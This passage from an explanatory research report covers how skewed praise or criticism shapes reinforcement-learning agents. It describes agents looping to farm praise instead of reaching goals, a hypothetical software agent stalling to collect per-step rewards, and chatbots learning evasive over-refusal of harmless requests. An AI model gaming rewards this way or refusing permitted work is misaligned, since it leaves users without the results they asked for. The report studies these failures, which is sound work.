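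The next table shows how large an arrival bonus a trainer would have to give to match the reward from that circuit. The agent is one step from the goal, and the last step earns the usual 0.5 plus the bonus.

| Discount factor | Value of looping forever | Bonus needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 1 | infinite | no bonus is enough |

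At 0.99, the bonus has to be 99 times the usual praise.

An agent can earn more reward by repeating a circuit than by reaching the goal, even if the trainer never praises a wrong step. Suppose she gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away from it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that steps forward and back forever earns a total of about 50, while one that walks straight to a goal 19 steps away earns only about 17.

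A praise skew makes positive circuits more likely, but balanced feedback can create them too, as it did in the virtual dog experiment by Ho and colleagues. The feedback of 38 of the 39 participants would have sent a reward-maximising dog with a discount factor of 0.99 into a loop. The dog chooses its moves, so it can repeat the well-praised ones and avoid most of the punished ones.

### Cars that unlearned the hill

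Knox and Stone first studied the problem with the simulated hill-climbing car. They fitted a reward model to the record of each of its 19 trainers. A new learning agent then practised with each model for 4,000 attempts, at discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

With a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top in time during the last 500 attempts under any of the 19 reward models. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same was true for 18 of them. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. When Knox and Stone watched the agents trained on five of the models at a discount factor of 1, each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

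The agents with a discount factor of 1 often drove well at first, but after varying lengths of time their performance quickly collapsed, so a short test could have missed the problem.

An important weakness of this analysis is that the 19 people had trained a myopic agent, which considers only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to one that planned ahead. To find out, the researchers needed people to train far-sighted agents in real time.

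### Live trainers in a grid world

In the live experiment, online workers taught robots with different discount factors to find water. The grid had 30 cells, and the shortest route to the water took 19 steps. Training ended once the robot had reached the water five times, or after 300 steps.

The robot used an algorithm called VI-TAMER, which has two parts. One part, taken from the researchers' earlier system TAMER, learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action. The other, called value iteration, repeatedly updates the long-run value of every cell:

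V(s) = the highest value, over all actions *a*, of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

R(s, a) is the predicted reward for taking action *a* in cell *s*, and *s′* is the cell where the robot ends up. The algorithm updated all 30 cells about 40 times per step, so the robot's plan stayed close to the best one for the feedback it had received. If the robot still avoided the water, bad planning was probably not the reason.

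Robots succeeded less often as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0.9 were significantly less likely than myopic robots to reach the water all five times (p = 0.03), and the difference was clearer at 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference at 0.7 was not significant. Each group had only seven to ten trainers.

Within each group, the robots that never reached the water received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of the robots that did. If the trainers had been reacting only to performance, the robots that failed would have had the lower ratios, so this is good evidence that the praise itself caused failures.

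After training, the researchers checked the 42 reward models for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of them. Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised had created one, so a trainer can be fairly critical overall and still make looping worthwhile for the agent. The seven trainers who created none had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment.

### Ignoring future praise

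Knox and Stone's first remedy is to make the agent myopic, so that future praise no longer gives it a reason to avoid the goal.

This works well if the trainer has already taken the future into account. When she praises a step because it leads towards the water, the agent only has to follow her judgement. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that people's choices between two pieces of behaviour often reflect how far each departs from the best possible decisions. A model fitted to those choices already accounts for long-run consequences, so an agent can choose the action with the highest score.

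Myopia fails if the trainer scores only the immediate result. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, where going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. A myopic agent goes right, even though going left is worth more at any discount factor above 0.6. TAMER also did badly with this kind of feedback in their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid. But they note that human trainers don't typically give such feedback.

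Another drawback is that a myopic agent learns which steps to take but not the goal they serve. The trainer has to guide it through every situation, and the agent may fail when something changes. Knox and Stone could measure this drawback only after they found a way to train far-sighted robots successfully.

### Making the task continue

Their second remedy is to turn the episodic task into a continuing one. When the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start, and the algorithm counts the praise the robot receives from then on as a result of its earlier choices, so reaching the goal no longer cuts off future praise.

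Adding the same amount *c* to the reward for each step now adds *c* / (1 − γ) to the value of every plan, however often the robot reaches the water, so it doesn't change which plan is best. With the trainer who gives +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, going to the water over and over earns an average of 1 per step, while going back and forth earns 0.5, so the robot now earns more by taking the useful route.

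This worked in the small grid world. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. Success rates at discount factors below 1 did not differ significantly. A discount factor of 1 makes little sense in an endless task, because many different plans can have infinite total reward.

The researchers then gave the successful robots two tests. In the first, each robot started once from each of ten cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water every time. In the second, an obstacle blocked the usual route. Nine of these 19 robots found another way, compared with one of the 14 robots with a discount factor of 0.9, one of the 12 with a discount factor of 1, and none with lower discount factors. The far-sighted robots seemed to have learned where the goal was as well as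 how to get there. However, some robots may have had more practice in the off-route cells, which could have affected the first test.

Robots that couldn't plan for the whole grid did no better in the continuing version of the task than in the episodic one. A further experiment used an algorithm that mainly updated the values of places within easy reach of the robot, as many learning algorithms do in large tasks. The typical robot took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar places look better than places whose value the robot hadn't yet updated.

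The car task gave a similar result. The continuing version improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by an average of 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But performance was still especially poor above 0.9. Knox and Stone therefore recommend myopic learning for practical use and continuing tasks for research on more capable agents.

### When criticism makes failure attractive

A trainer could remove every positive circuit by giving only negative rewards. Each step would then lower the agent's total reward, so the agent would have a reason to reach an end state as soon as possible. Knox and Stone reject this strategy because it assumes that every end state is a goal.

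Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99. The total discounted reward is −50 for wandering forever and about −8.7 for walking to a goal 19 steps away. If there is also a pit five steps away that ends the attempt, walking into it gives about −2.5. The agent therefore does best by walking into the pit, unless the trainer adds a punishment of more than about 6.5 for falling in, 13 times the penalty for an ordinary step.

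Knox and Stone added such a pit to their grid world, closer to the start than the water was. All the robots had a discount factor of 0.99. Those using VI-TAMER were far more likely to reach the water ten times in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001). In the episodic version, the weaker planner reached the water more reliably than VI-TAMER. The researchers suspect that the weaker planner did better because it was less likely to find the positive circuits.

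Poole and Lee mention removing only the positive feedback as a way to avoid positive circuits. But they warn that an agent that never received praise might have less information, which could make complex tasks harder to learn.

### The same bias without a human trainer

Adversarial imitation learning can produce both problems without any live feedback. In this method, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The algorithm turns *D* into a reward that is higher when the agent behaves more like the expert.

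*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for this reward can itself favour long or short attempts. Two common choices are −log(1 − *D*), which is never negative and so acts like constant praise, and log(*D*), which is never positive and so acts like constant criticism.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that an agent can collect more reward by delaying the goal, even with an ideal discriminator that rewards only the expert's actions. The paper calls this survival bias. In its smallest example, the expert moves from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal. The first step earns 0.3, the second earns 0.477, and a step back from 2 to 1 earns almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77. An agent that goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to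 2 again and then to the goal collects about 1.06, because it earns the first step's reward twice.

Constant praise can also help if the task is to keep going. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output *D* = 0.5. The robot saw no demonstrations and received the same positive reward for every step, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright longer was part of doing well.

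The same type of reward failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to finish a task quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations. The researchers fixed this by also learning a reward for the end state, instead of assuming it was zero. If the expert's demonstrations end at the goal, the discriminator can learn that stopping there is expert behaviour and reward it. With this change, the arm learned the task quickly. Knox and Stone had mentioned a similar idea, a positive reward for having finished, but had not tested it separately.

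### Which language-model agents are at risk?

Constant praise can stop a language-model agent from finishing its task if its training adds up rewards over several steps, the agent can affect how many steps there are, and the rewards stop when it finishes. The agent must also have some behaviour it can repeat for a net gain in reward.

Ordinary chatbot training doesn't meet these conditions because, as Knox and colleagues point out, it amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. A chatbot trained this way can't increase its reward by postponing a useful answer to collect praise later in the conversation. If developers instead rewarded it for the total number of thumbs-up in a conversation, it could get more reward by prolonging the conversation.

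For agents that browse the web or write software over many steps, the risk depends on how the reward arrives:

| Reward during training | What can pay |
|---|---|
| One score for the finished task | Finishing well, since extra steps earn nothing |
| Praise for each step until the agent stops | Repeating steps that earn praise |
| Praise for each step, up to a fixed limit | Using up the limit, then perhaps finishing |
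| A penalty for each step until the agent stops | Stopping early, even with the task unfinished |

Suppose a software agent gets a reward of 0.2 for each step that looks sensible and 5 for completing the task. It earns 9 if it finishes in 20 steps, but 12 if it spends 60 steps rereading files and never finishes. Subtracting a baseline from each attempt's total doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is the average of the two totals, the finished attempt gets −1.5 and the unfinished one gets +1.5, so training still favors the unfinished attempt.

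Pairwise comparisons don't necessarily solve this problem either. If raters compare two clips of equal length, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between the clips' totals, so the comparisons can't determine whether a typical step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero. This matters once an agent adds up the learned rewards over attempts of different lengths. Knox and colleagues found that the damage from errors in such a reward depends on the highest total that any loop offers. An agent could therefore learn to stall or quit early even if no rater was too generous or too harsh.

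## Does heavy criticism make agents too cautious?

Heavy criticism can make an agent avoid risks worth taking. This happens if bad surprises change its estimates more than good ones do, or if it stops trying anything that drew criticism early. Based on the published evidence, language models seem to refuse harmless requests more because of the instructions raters received and developers' own safety rules than because raters were too harsh.

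### When bad surprises count for more

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, *V*, of what an option is worth. After each try, the algorithm moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

new V = V + α × (reward − V)

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves. The prediction error, or surprise, is the difference between the reward and the estimate.

Suppose an algorithm learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones. One option pays +1 or −1 at even odds, so it is worth 0 on average. The estimate settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

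½ × α × (1 − V) = ½ × 2α × (V + 1)

1 − V = 2V + 2

V = −1/3

An option that always pays 0 now looks better to the agent than the gamble, although the two are worth the same. The agent would value the gamble at 0 only if it paid +1 two-thirds of the time.

A rater who doubles all her criticism also puts the agent off this gamble, but her effect on other options is different:

| Option | True average | Estimate if the rater doubles criticism | Estimate if bad surprises count double |
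|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Always −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| +3 or +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

The harsh rater lowers the estimate of anything she criticises, however predictable it is. The lopsided learner undervalues only variable options, and does so even when it receives only praise. In the last row, for example, a reward of +1 is less than the agent expected. More generous scores would therefore not correct the lopsided learner's caution.

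Some designers want an agent to be cautious. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes algorithms that weigh good and bad surprises differently to control how much risk an agent takes. Alternatively, an agent can plan specifically for the worst outcomes, so that it avoids disasters without also avoiding pleasant surprises.

### Do people learn more from bad news?

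People who learn faster from bad surprises seem to avoid risk. In an experiment by Niv and colleagues, 16 people chose between options that included a sure 20 cents and a gamble that paid 0 or 40 cents at even odds. If bad surprises counted twice as much as good ones, the gamble would seem worth only about 13 cents. Mahajan and Seymour report that more risk-averse participants tended to have a higher learning rate for bad surprises.

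On some trials, participants had to take whichever option appeared. According to *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, this ensured that they kept experiencing options they disliked. Without those trials, they might have undervalued the gamble because they had stopped trying it.

Most evidence on people, however, suggests that they learn more from good news than from bad. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reviewed learning rates from different tasks and species and generally found this pattern, which makes learners too optimistic. If the learning rates in the earlier example were swapped, the gamble's estimated value would settle at +1/3 and it would look better than a certain 0. This doesn't contradict loss aversion, because someone can dislike a loss intensely and still be slow to change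 their expectations after one.

People may seem to ignore bad results for several reasons. One possibility, considered in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, is that they believe feedback that reflects well on their choices and dismiss the rest as false. Another possibility is that they tend to repeat their choices whatever the result.

*Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* tested the second explanation on data from 20 people in an earlier experiment by Palminteri and colleagues. Under a standard model, people learned faster from good outcomes than from bad ones (p = 0.03). When the model also included a gradually building tendency to repeat past choices, the difference nearly disappeared (p = 0.88). The positivity bias may therefore be smaller than it seems, but this is not evidence that people learn more from bad outcomes.

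We can't infer from these studies how an artificial agent learns, since its designers choose the learning rates. The designers might even have a reason to make it learn more from good news than from bad. *Do Some Cognitive Biases Contaminate Even Our Simplest Mental Mechanisms?*, a press release from the French medical research institute Inserm, describes simulations in which algorithms with a confirmation bias learned better in a wide range of situations.

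### Why early criticism can last

An agent that learns equally from good and bad results can also become too cautious if it chooses what to try next. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Someone who burns a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves from then on, and so never find out that most are cold.

Suppose a robot has a familiar way of stacking boxes that always earns +1. A new way earns +4 or −1 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5. The robot tries the new way and keeps using it as long as its average score stays above +1. Half of such robots get −1 on the first try and give up on the new way for good. Another eighth get +4 followed by −1 twice, which brings the average down to 0.67, so they give up too. Within three tries, 62.5% of the robots have abandoned the better method.

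A robot that overrates a method is more likely to discover its mistake, because it keeps using the method and collecting scores. The trainer in this example is fair. If she instead took 4 points off the first attempt at an unfamiliar method, every robot would give up after one try, even if her later scores would have been accurate.

Denrell and March found that learners take more risks and try more new things when they adapt slowly or imprecisely. If each robot had to try the new method at least twice before judging it, only half would abandon it within three tries. But slow learners also persist longer with methods that really are bad.

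An agent can come to underestimate an option even if it only tries it fewer times after bad results, rather than giving up completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The option's results have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time.

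This happens because later results dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two results average +1, ten more results typically bring the overall average down to about 0.17. If they average −1, one more result typically brings it up only to −0.67. The bias fades as the learner collects more results, and it reverses if the learner tries an option more often after a bad start, as when a trainer makes an agent practise whatever it does badly.

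False impressions may last longer when people are trying to avoid losses. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. In the first 16 draws, participants saw one bag 12 times and the other four times, which was meant to make one seem better. They then chose freely. The researchers found no lasting bias in an experiment where the balls brought a gain or nothing. In another, where the balls brought a loss or nothing, participants' choices and estimates of the odds both showed signs of lasting bias. This suggests that trainers should be especially careful with feedback that consists only of criticism, although people's reactions to losing money may not carry over to a learning algorithm.

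Chatbot training could have a similar problem if raters judge only what the current model writes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on new comparisons of their replies. The researchers were concerned that RLHF would make the replies less varied, so they had raters talk to several versions of the model at once. Even so, if every version had stopped writing a certain kind of reply, the raters could not have corrected an earlier bad judgement of it.

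### When does refusing pay?

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. A model can learn to do this if its training penalises a harmful answer much more than an unhelpful one.

Suppose a useful, harmless answer earns +1, a refusal earns 0 and a harmful answer earns −*L*. If the chance that an answer would be harmful is *q*, answering earns (1 − *q*) − *qL* on average. Refusing is then the better choice whenever:

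q > 1 / (1 + L)

If raters give 1 point for a harmless answer and 0 for a refusal, and take off 1 point for a harmful answer, the model should refuse when the chance of harm is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the penalty for harm is 9 points, and to 1% if it is 99. If the raters also took off a point for every refusal, the threshold with the 9-point penalty would double to 20%.

A low threshold can be correct. If a harmful answer does 99 times as much damage as a useful answer does good, it makes sense to refuse 98 harmless requests to prevent two harmful answers. The feedback is skewed toward criticism only if raters punish harm more than it warrants.

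### Evasive answers in early training

Anthropic's early models are the clearest historical example of caution learned from human feedback. Many of them overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, raters chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The model could therefore score very well on harmlessness just by recognising a harmful request and giving a reply such as "I can't answer that". The harmlessness comparisons taught the model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a good response, such as explaining why a request was harmful.

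The two goals also conflicted. Reward models trained on only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, which suggests that the balance of prompts had contributed to it.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, later concluded that raters had rewarded evasiveness because of their instructions. The company had asked them only which reply was less harmful, or sometimes which was more harmful, and an evasive reply does well on either question. Raters could therefore have favored evasive replies just by following the instructions, without particularly disliking risk.

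For new tests of the models, the company told raters to prefer a thoughtful, open reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. In these tests, the harmlessness score of the model trained on both sets of comparisons fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the model was becoming more evasive and that raters were marking it down for this. The company had also switched to a different group of raters, so the new instructions may not explain all the differences from its earlier results.

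The same researchers then replaced the human judgements of harm with those of an AI model that followed written principles. The resulting chatbot was almost never evasive, but too much training made it scold users or add stock reassurances. Rewriting the principles to discourage such overreactions seemed to help.

### Do raters prefer refusals?

People often dislike refusals when they are free to judge for themselves. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Meta's data on which answers users marked with a heart also show that users dislike refusals.

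Training only on users' reactions to refusals could make a model too willing to help, because users may also complain about justified refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' follow-up messages, therefore has a language model check whether each refused request was harmful, to separate justified refusals from unjustified ones.

A cautious model can refuse, but it can also hedge by giving a vague answer or burying a useful one under warnings. Raters who punish mistakes severely might encourage hedging. But the reward models described earlier tended to score confident answers higher, which would discourage it.

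### Refusal as company policy

Developers also deliberately train models to refuse certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier rules told models to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. A model that followed these rules would refuse some harmless requests even if nobody's ratings were skewed.

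The rules could also make a model cautious about the wrong things. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked in neutral language how to ignite a material commonly used in fireworks. It refused when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed both the rules and the training. The new rules restrict answers that would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of car thieves' well-known methods, but not detailed help with a theft. It should still refuse if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

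The new training method, called safe-completion, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness, a safe partial answer 0.6 and a bare refusal 0.1, but a full answer that turns out to be seriously unsafe scores 0. If the model could only answer fully or refuse, it should answer fully unless the chance of an unsafe answer was above 90%. If it can also give the partial answer, it should switch to that once the chance is above 40%, which makes it safer without increasing its incentive to refuse.

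Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, which they tested on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher for harmless and unclear prompts and more than one point higher, on a four-point scale, for malicious ones.

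A bare refusal got the lowest helpfulness score, so a model could improve on malicious prompts by refusing more politely and suggesting an alternative. The large gain on those prompts is therefore not evidence of less over-refusal. The smaller gain on harmless prompts is more relevant, although it could come from better answers as well as fewer refusals.

OpenAI also asked people, who did not see the company's policy, to compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and preferred it overall when asked to balance helpfulness against harm. At least with these instructions, human judges did not push the model towards refusing.

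### Reducing over-refusal

Developers can also cause over-refusal without any ratings, through the example answers they use in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on bare refusals, on explanations of why the request was a problem, or on both. Models trained only on explanations refused the fewest harmless requests and were about as safe as the others. Cutting the explanations to one sentence had only small, mixed effects, so length doesn't explain the difference. Models trained on both behaved more like those trained on bare refusals.

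Another approach is to penalise false refusals directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores on harmless prompts, one for how helpful the answer is and one for whether the model answered at all. For testing, it uses a five-point severity scale that counts hedging and partial answers as mild refusals. A yes-or-no measure could miss a model that replaced its refusals with vague answers.

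Measures based on wording can overstate refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities a model gives to a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". This can detect a tendency to refuse before the model has written anything. But the list includes "No,", which could also begin a helpful answer to a factual question.

None of these measures alone shows whether raters make models too cautious. To find out, a developer could first count refusals of requests that its written policy allows, since the policy can't justify those. It could then train two models with the same policy and prompts but different rating instructions, and compare how often each refuses. Anthropic's change of instructions came close to this test, but it applied only to the evaluation of its models, not to the comparisons used to train their reward models.

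## How do praise and criticism change exploration?

An agent explores when it tries something other than its usual choice. Praise tends to make an agent repeat what it just did, while criticism pushes it towards alternatives. Experiments on language models mostly fit this pattern, but strong criticism can also make training collapse or push a model towards worse answers. If an agent estimates what each place or action is worth, the effect of praise or criticism also depends on the value it gives to those it hasn't tried.

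### One learning step with three actions

Suppose an agent takes action A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. A policy-gradient algorithm keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. After each attempt, it changes all three scores:

change for the action taken = step size × reward × (1 − p)

change for every other action = −step size × reward × p

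Here *p* is the action's current probability. With a step size of 1, a reward of +1 for A raises A's score by 0.4 and lowers B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. A reward of −1 does the opposite. The table shows the resulting probabilities and their entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1.58 if all three actions are equally likely.

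| Step | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 |
| Reward A | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% | 1.05 |
| Punish A | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% | 1.41 |
| Reward C | 41.3% | 27.9% | 30.8% | 1.56 |
| Punish C | 71.0% | 26.3% | 2.6% | 1.00 |

Rewarding A takes probability from both B and C, while punishing A gives most of the lost probability to B, which was already likelier than C. A trainer who praises everything will praise A most often because the agent takes it most often. Praise for C is rarer but has a larger effect each time, so the changes to the scores cancel on average. But a run of early praise for one action can still make it a habit before the agent has tried the others much.

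Feedback on a rare action has the opposite effect on entropy. Praise for C spreads the agent's choices more evenly, while punishment for C concentrates them on A. Punishing C makes even B less likely, because A's score rises by more than B's. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same exception in a language model. Extra reward for unlikely words in correct answers raised entropy, and extra punishment for unlikely words in wrong answers lowered it.

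### Learning only from successes or only from failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied positive and negative feedback separately. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of each model learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones.

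The researchers measured how often a model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of many attempts succeeded. The second measure depends on how much the model's attempts vary. Suppose a model is given two problems. If it always solves one and never the other, it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. If it instead solves each problem half the time, it scores 50% with one attempt but 99.9% with ten.

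The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test and on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
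| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Learning only from successes made the model better at its first attempt but worse than the untrained model when both had many attempts. Its entropy dropped quickly, meaning its answers became less varied. Learning only from failures improved the first attempt almost as much without losing that variety. The MATH result is stronger evidence than the AIME result, because AIME has only 30 problems and the scores for 256 attempts differ by at most four problems.

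Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its mode for reasoning at length before answering turned off. Training on successes alone did not improve the model, but training on failures alone brought its first-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved with the reasoning mode on. They conclude that praise reinforced the model's dominant way of answering and suppressed a better one that it already had.

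In theory, the two kinds of training should have the same average effect. Giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one differs from giving 0 and −1 only by a constant, which cancels out on average. The differences in the experiment must therefore come from factors this average leaves out, such as the small number of answers per problem and how the software adjusts the size of each step.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of criticism to how it redistributes probability. In their equations, as in the three-action example, penalizing an answer raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. A model with good alternatives can therefore improve without being shown a correct answer. This may not work for a model that is weak in the subject, and the researchers chose Qwen models because they already reason well. Even these models declined in performance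 after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone. Adding successes at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and got less favourable results for criticism. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, either kind of feedback alone improved the training reward, but using both worked better. Either kind alone damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when it learned only from failures, and began guessing answers without working through the problem when it learned only from successes.

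They also counted short word sequences that a model had not produced before, and found the most in models trained on failures. They treat this as a sign of discovery. But garbled text also contains new word sequences, so the count doesn't measure how much of the exploration was useful.

### How much should each kind count?

Several later experiments varied the weights instead of discarding one kind of feedback. Tang and colleagues got their best results on new problems when successes had half the weight of failures. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, preferred to give positive answers about one-fifth the weight of negative ones for medical questions without a single correct answer. They counted an answer as positive if it scored at least the average for its group. When they gave positive answers five times the weight of negative ones, the model's entropy collapsed almost completely.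 With the weights reversed, the model earned the highest reward but fluctuated late in training.

The one-to-five ratio depends on the measures used to choose it. Zeng and colleagues compared ratios by how closely the answers matched a reference answer in wording and meaning. When an AI judge scored the model's reasoning on one of the two datasets, training on positive answers alone scored 0.783 and training on negative ones alone scored 0.544. Someone who cared mainly about the judge's score might choose a different ratio.

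Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, challenge the idea that criticism shifts probability to sensible alternatives. Most language-model training uses an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each step. They show that when punishment outweighs reward, Adam raises the scores of all the words the model never chose by roughly the same amount, however implausible they are. This could help explain the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with equal total weights on reward and punishment, and adding extra punishment only if entropy collapses.

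The same study also found that models with higher entropy tended to produce less diverse output. Success over many attempts depended more on which problems the training emphasised than on entropy, and was highest when training focused on problems that the model solved 25% to 40% of the time.

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about entropy in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*. GRPO already gives more weight to rare successes. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. Applying this weighting only to successes raised both entropy and accuracy, while applying it only to failures lowered entropy but still raised accuracy. Rewarding the model for being less predictable raised entropy but did not help it with problems it had never solved.

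Criticism may be more accurate than praise, which is one reason to rely on it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) looks at programs checked with a few public tests. A program that fails such a test is certainly wrong, but on one set of problems about two-thirds of the programs that passed were wrong too. The paper's method learns only from the failures, and skips a problem if every answer fails, because there is then no indication of which answers should become more likely. Across five sets of coding, logic and mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 52.9% within 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. A polite rater who praises freely but criticises only real faults would produce the same pattern of errors.

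No humans rated the answers in these experiments. Most used automatic checks of correctness, and the medical study combined an AI judge with comparisons to a reference answer. So the experiments test how reward and punishment affect a model, not what happens when human raters are too generous or too harsh. Zhu and colleagues point out that RLHF usually subtracts the average reward, so whether an answer counts as positive depends on the other answers in its batch. Being equally generous to every answer therefore doesn't change which ones count as positive. Generosity is more likely to narrow behaviour if developers use raw scores or train only on the answers that raters approved.

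### When punishment backfires

Training often punishes a wrong answer by lowering the logarithm of its probability. The logarithm can keep falling indefinitely, because each halving of the probability lowers it by the same amount, whether from 10% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%. *RIFT* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

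A model that learns from its own fresh answers soon stops producing a wrong answer and so stops being punished for it, but a model that learns from a fixed record can be punished for the same answer again and again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that this repeated punishment eventually causes degenerate behaviour, and that common safeguards work by partly ignoring the failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyses one of these safeguards, a lower baseline, which gives more weight to successes and keeps the model close to the recorded answers. The problem is relevant to human feedback because people often rate answers from an older version of the model.

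Training on fresh answers can still collapse. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traced one collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, which punished words in wrong answers by cutting their probability too sharply. Blocking such updates kept training stable. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that training also collapsed when it kept the punishments for answers the model considered very likely, even if it removed the rewards for such answers. The Adam optimizer can rescale small gradients into large changes, so punishment can strongly affect even words the model is nearly certain of. Zhu and colleagues had argued that punishment barely changes such words because their gradients are small.

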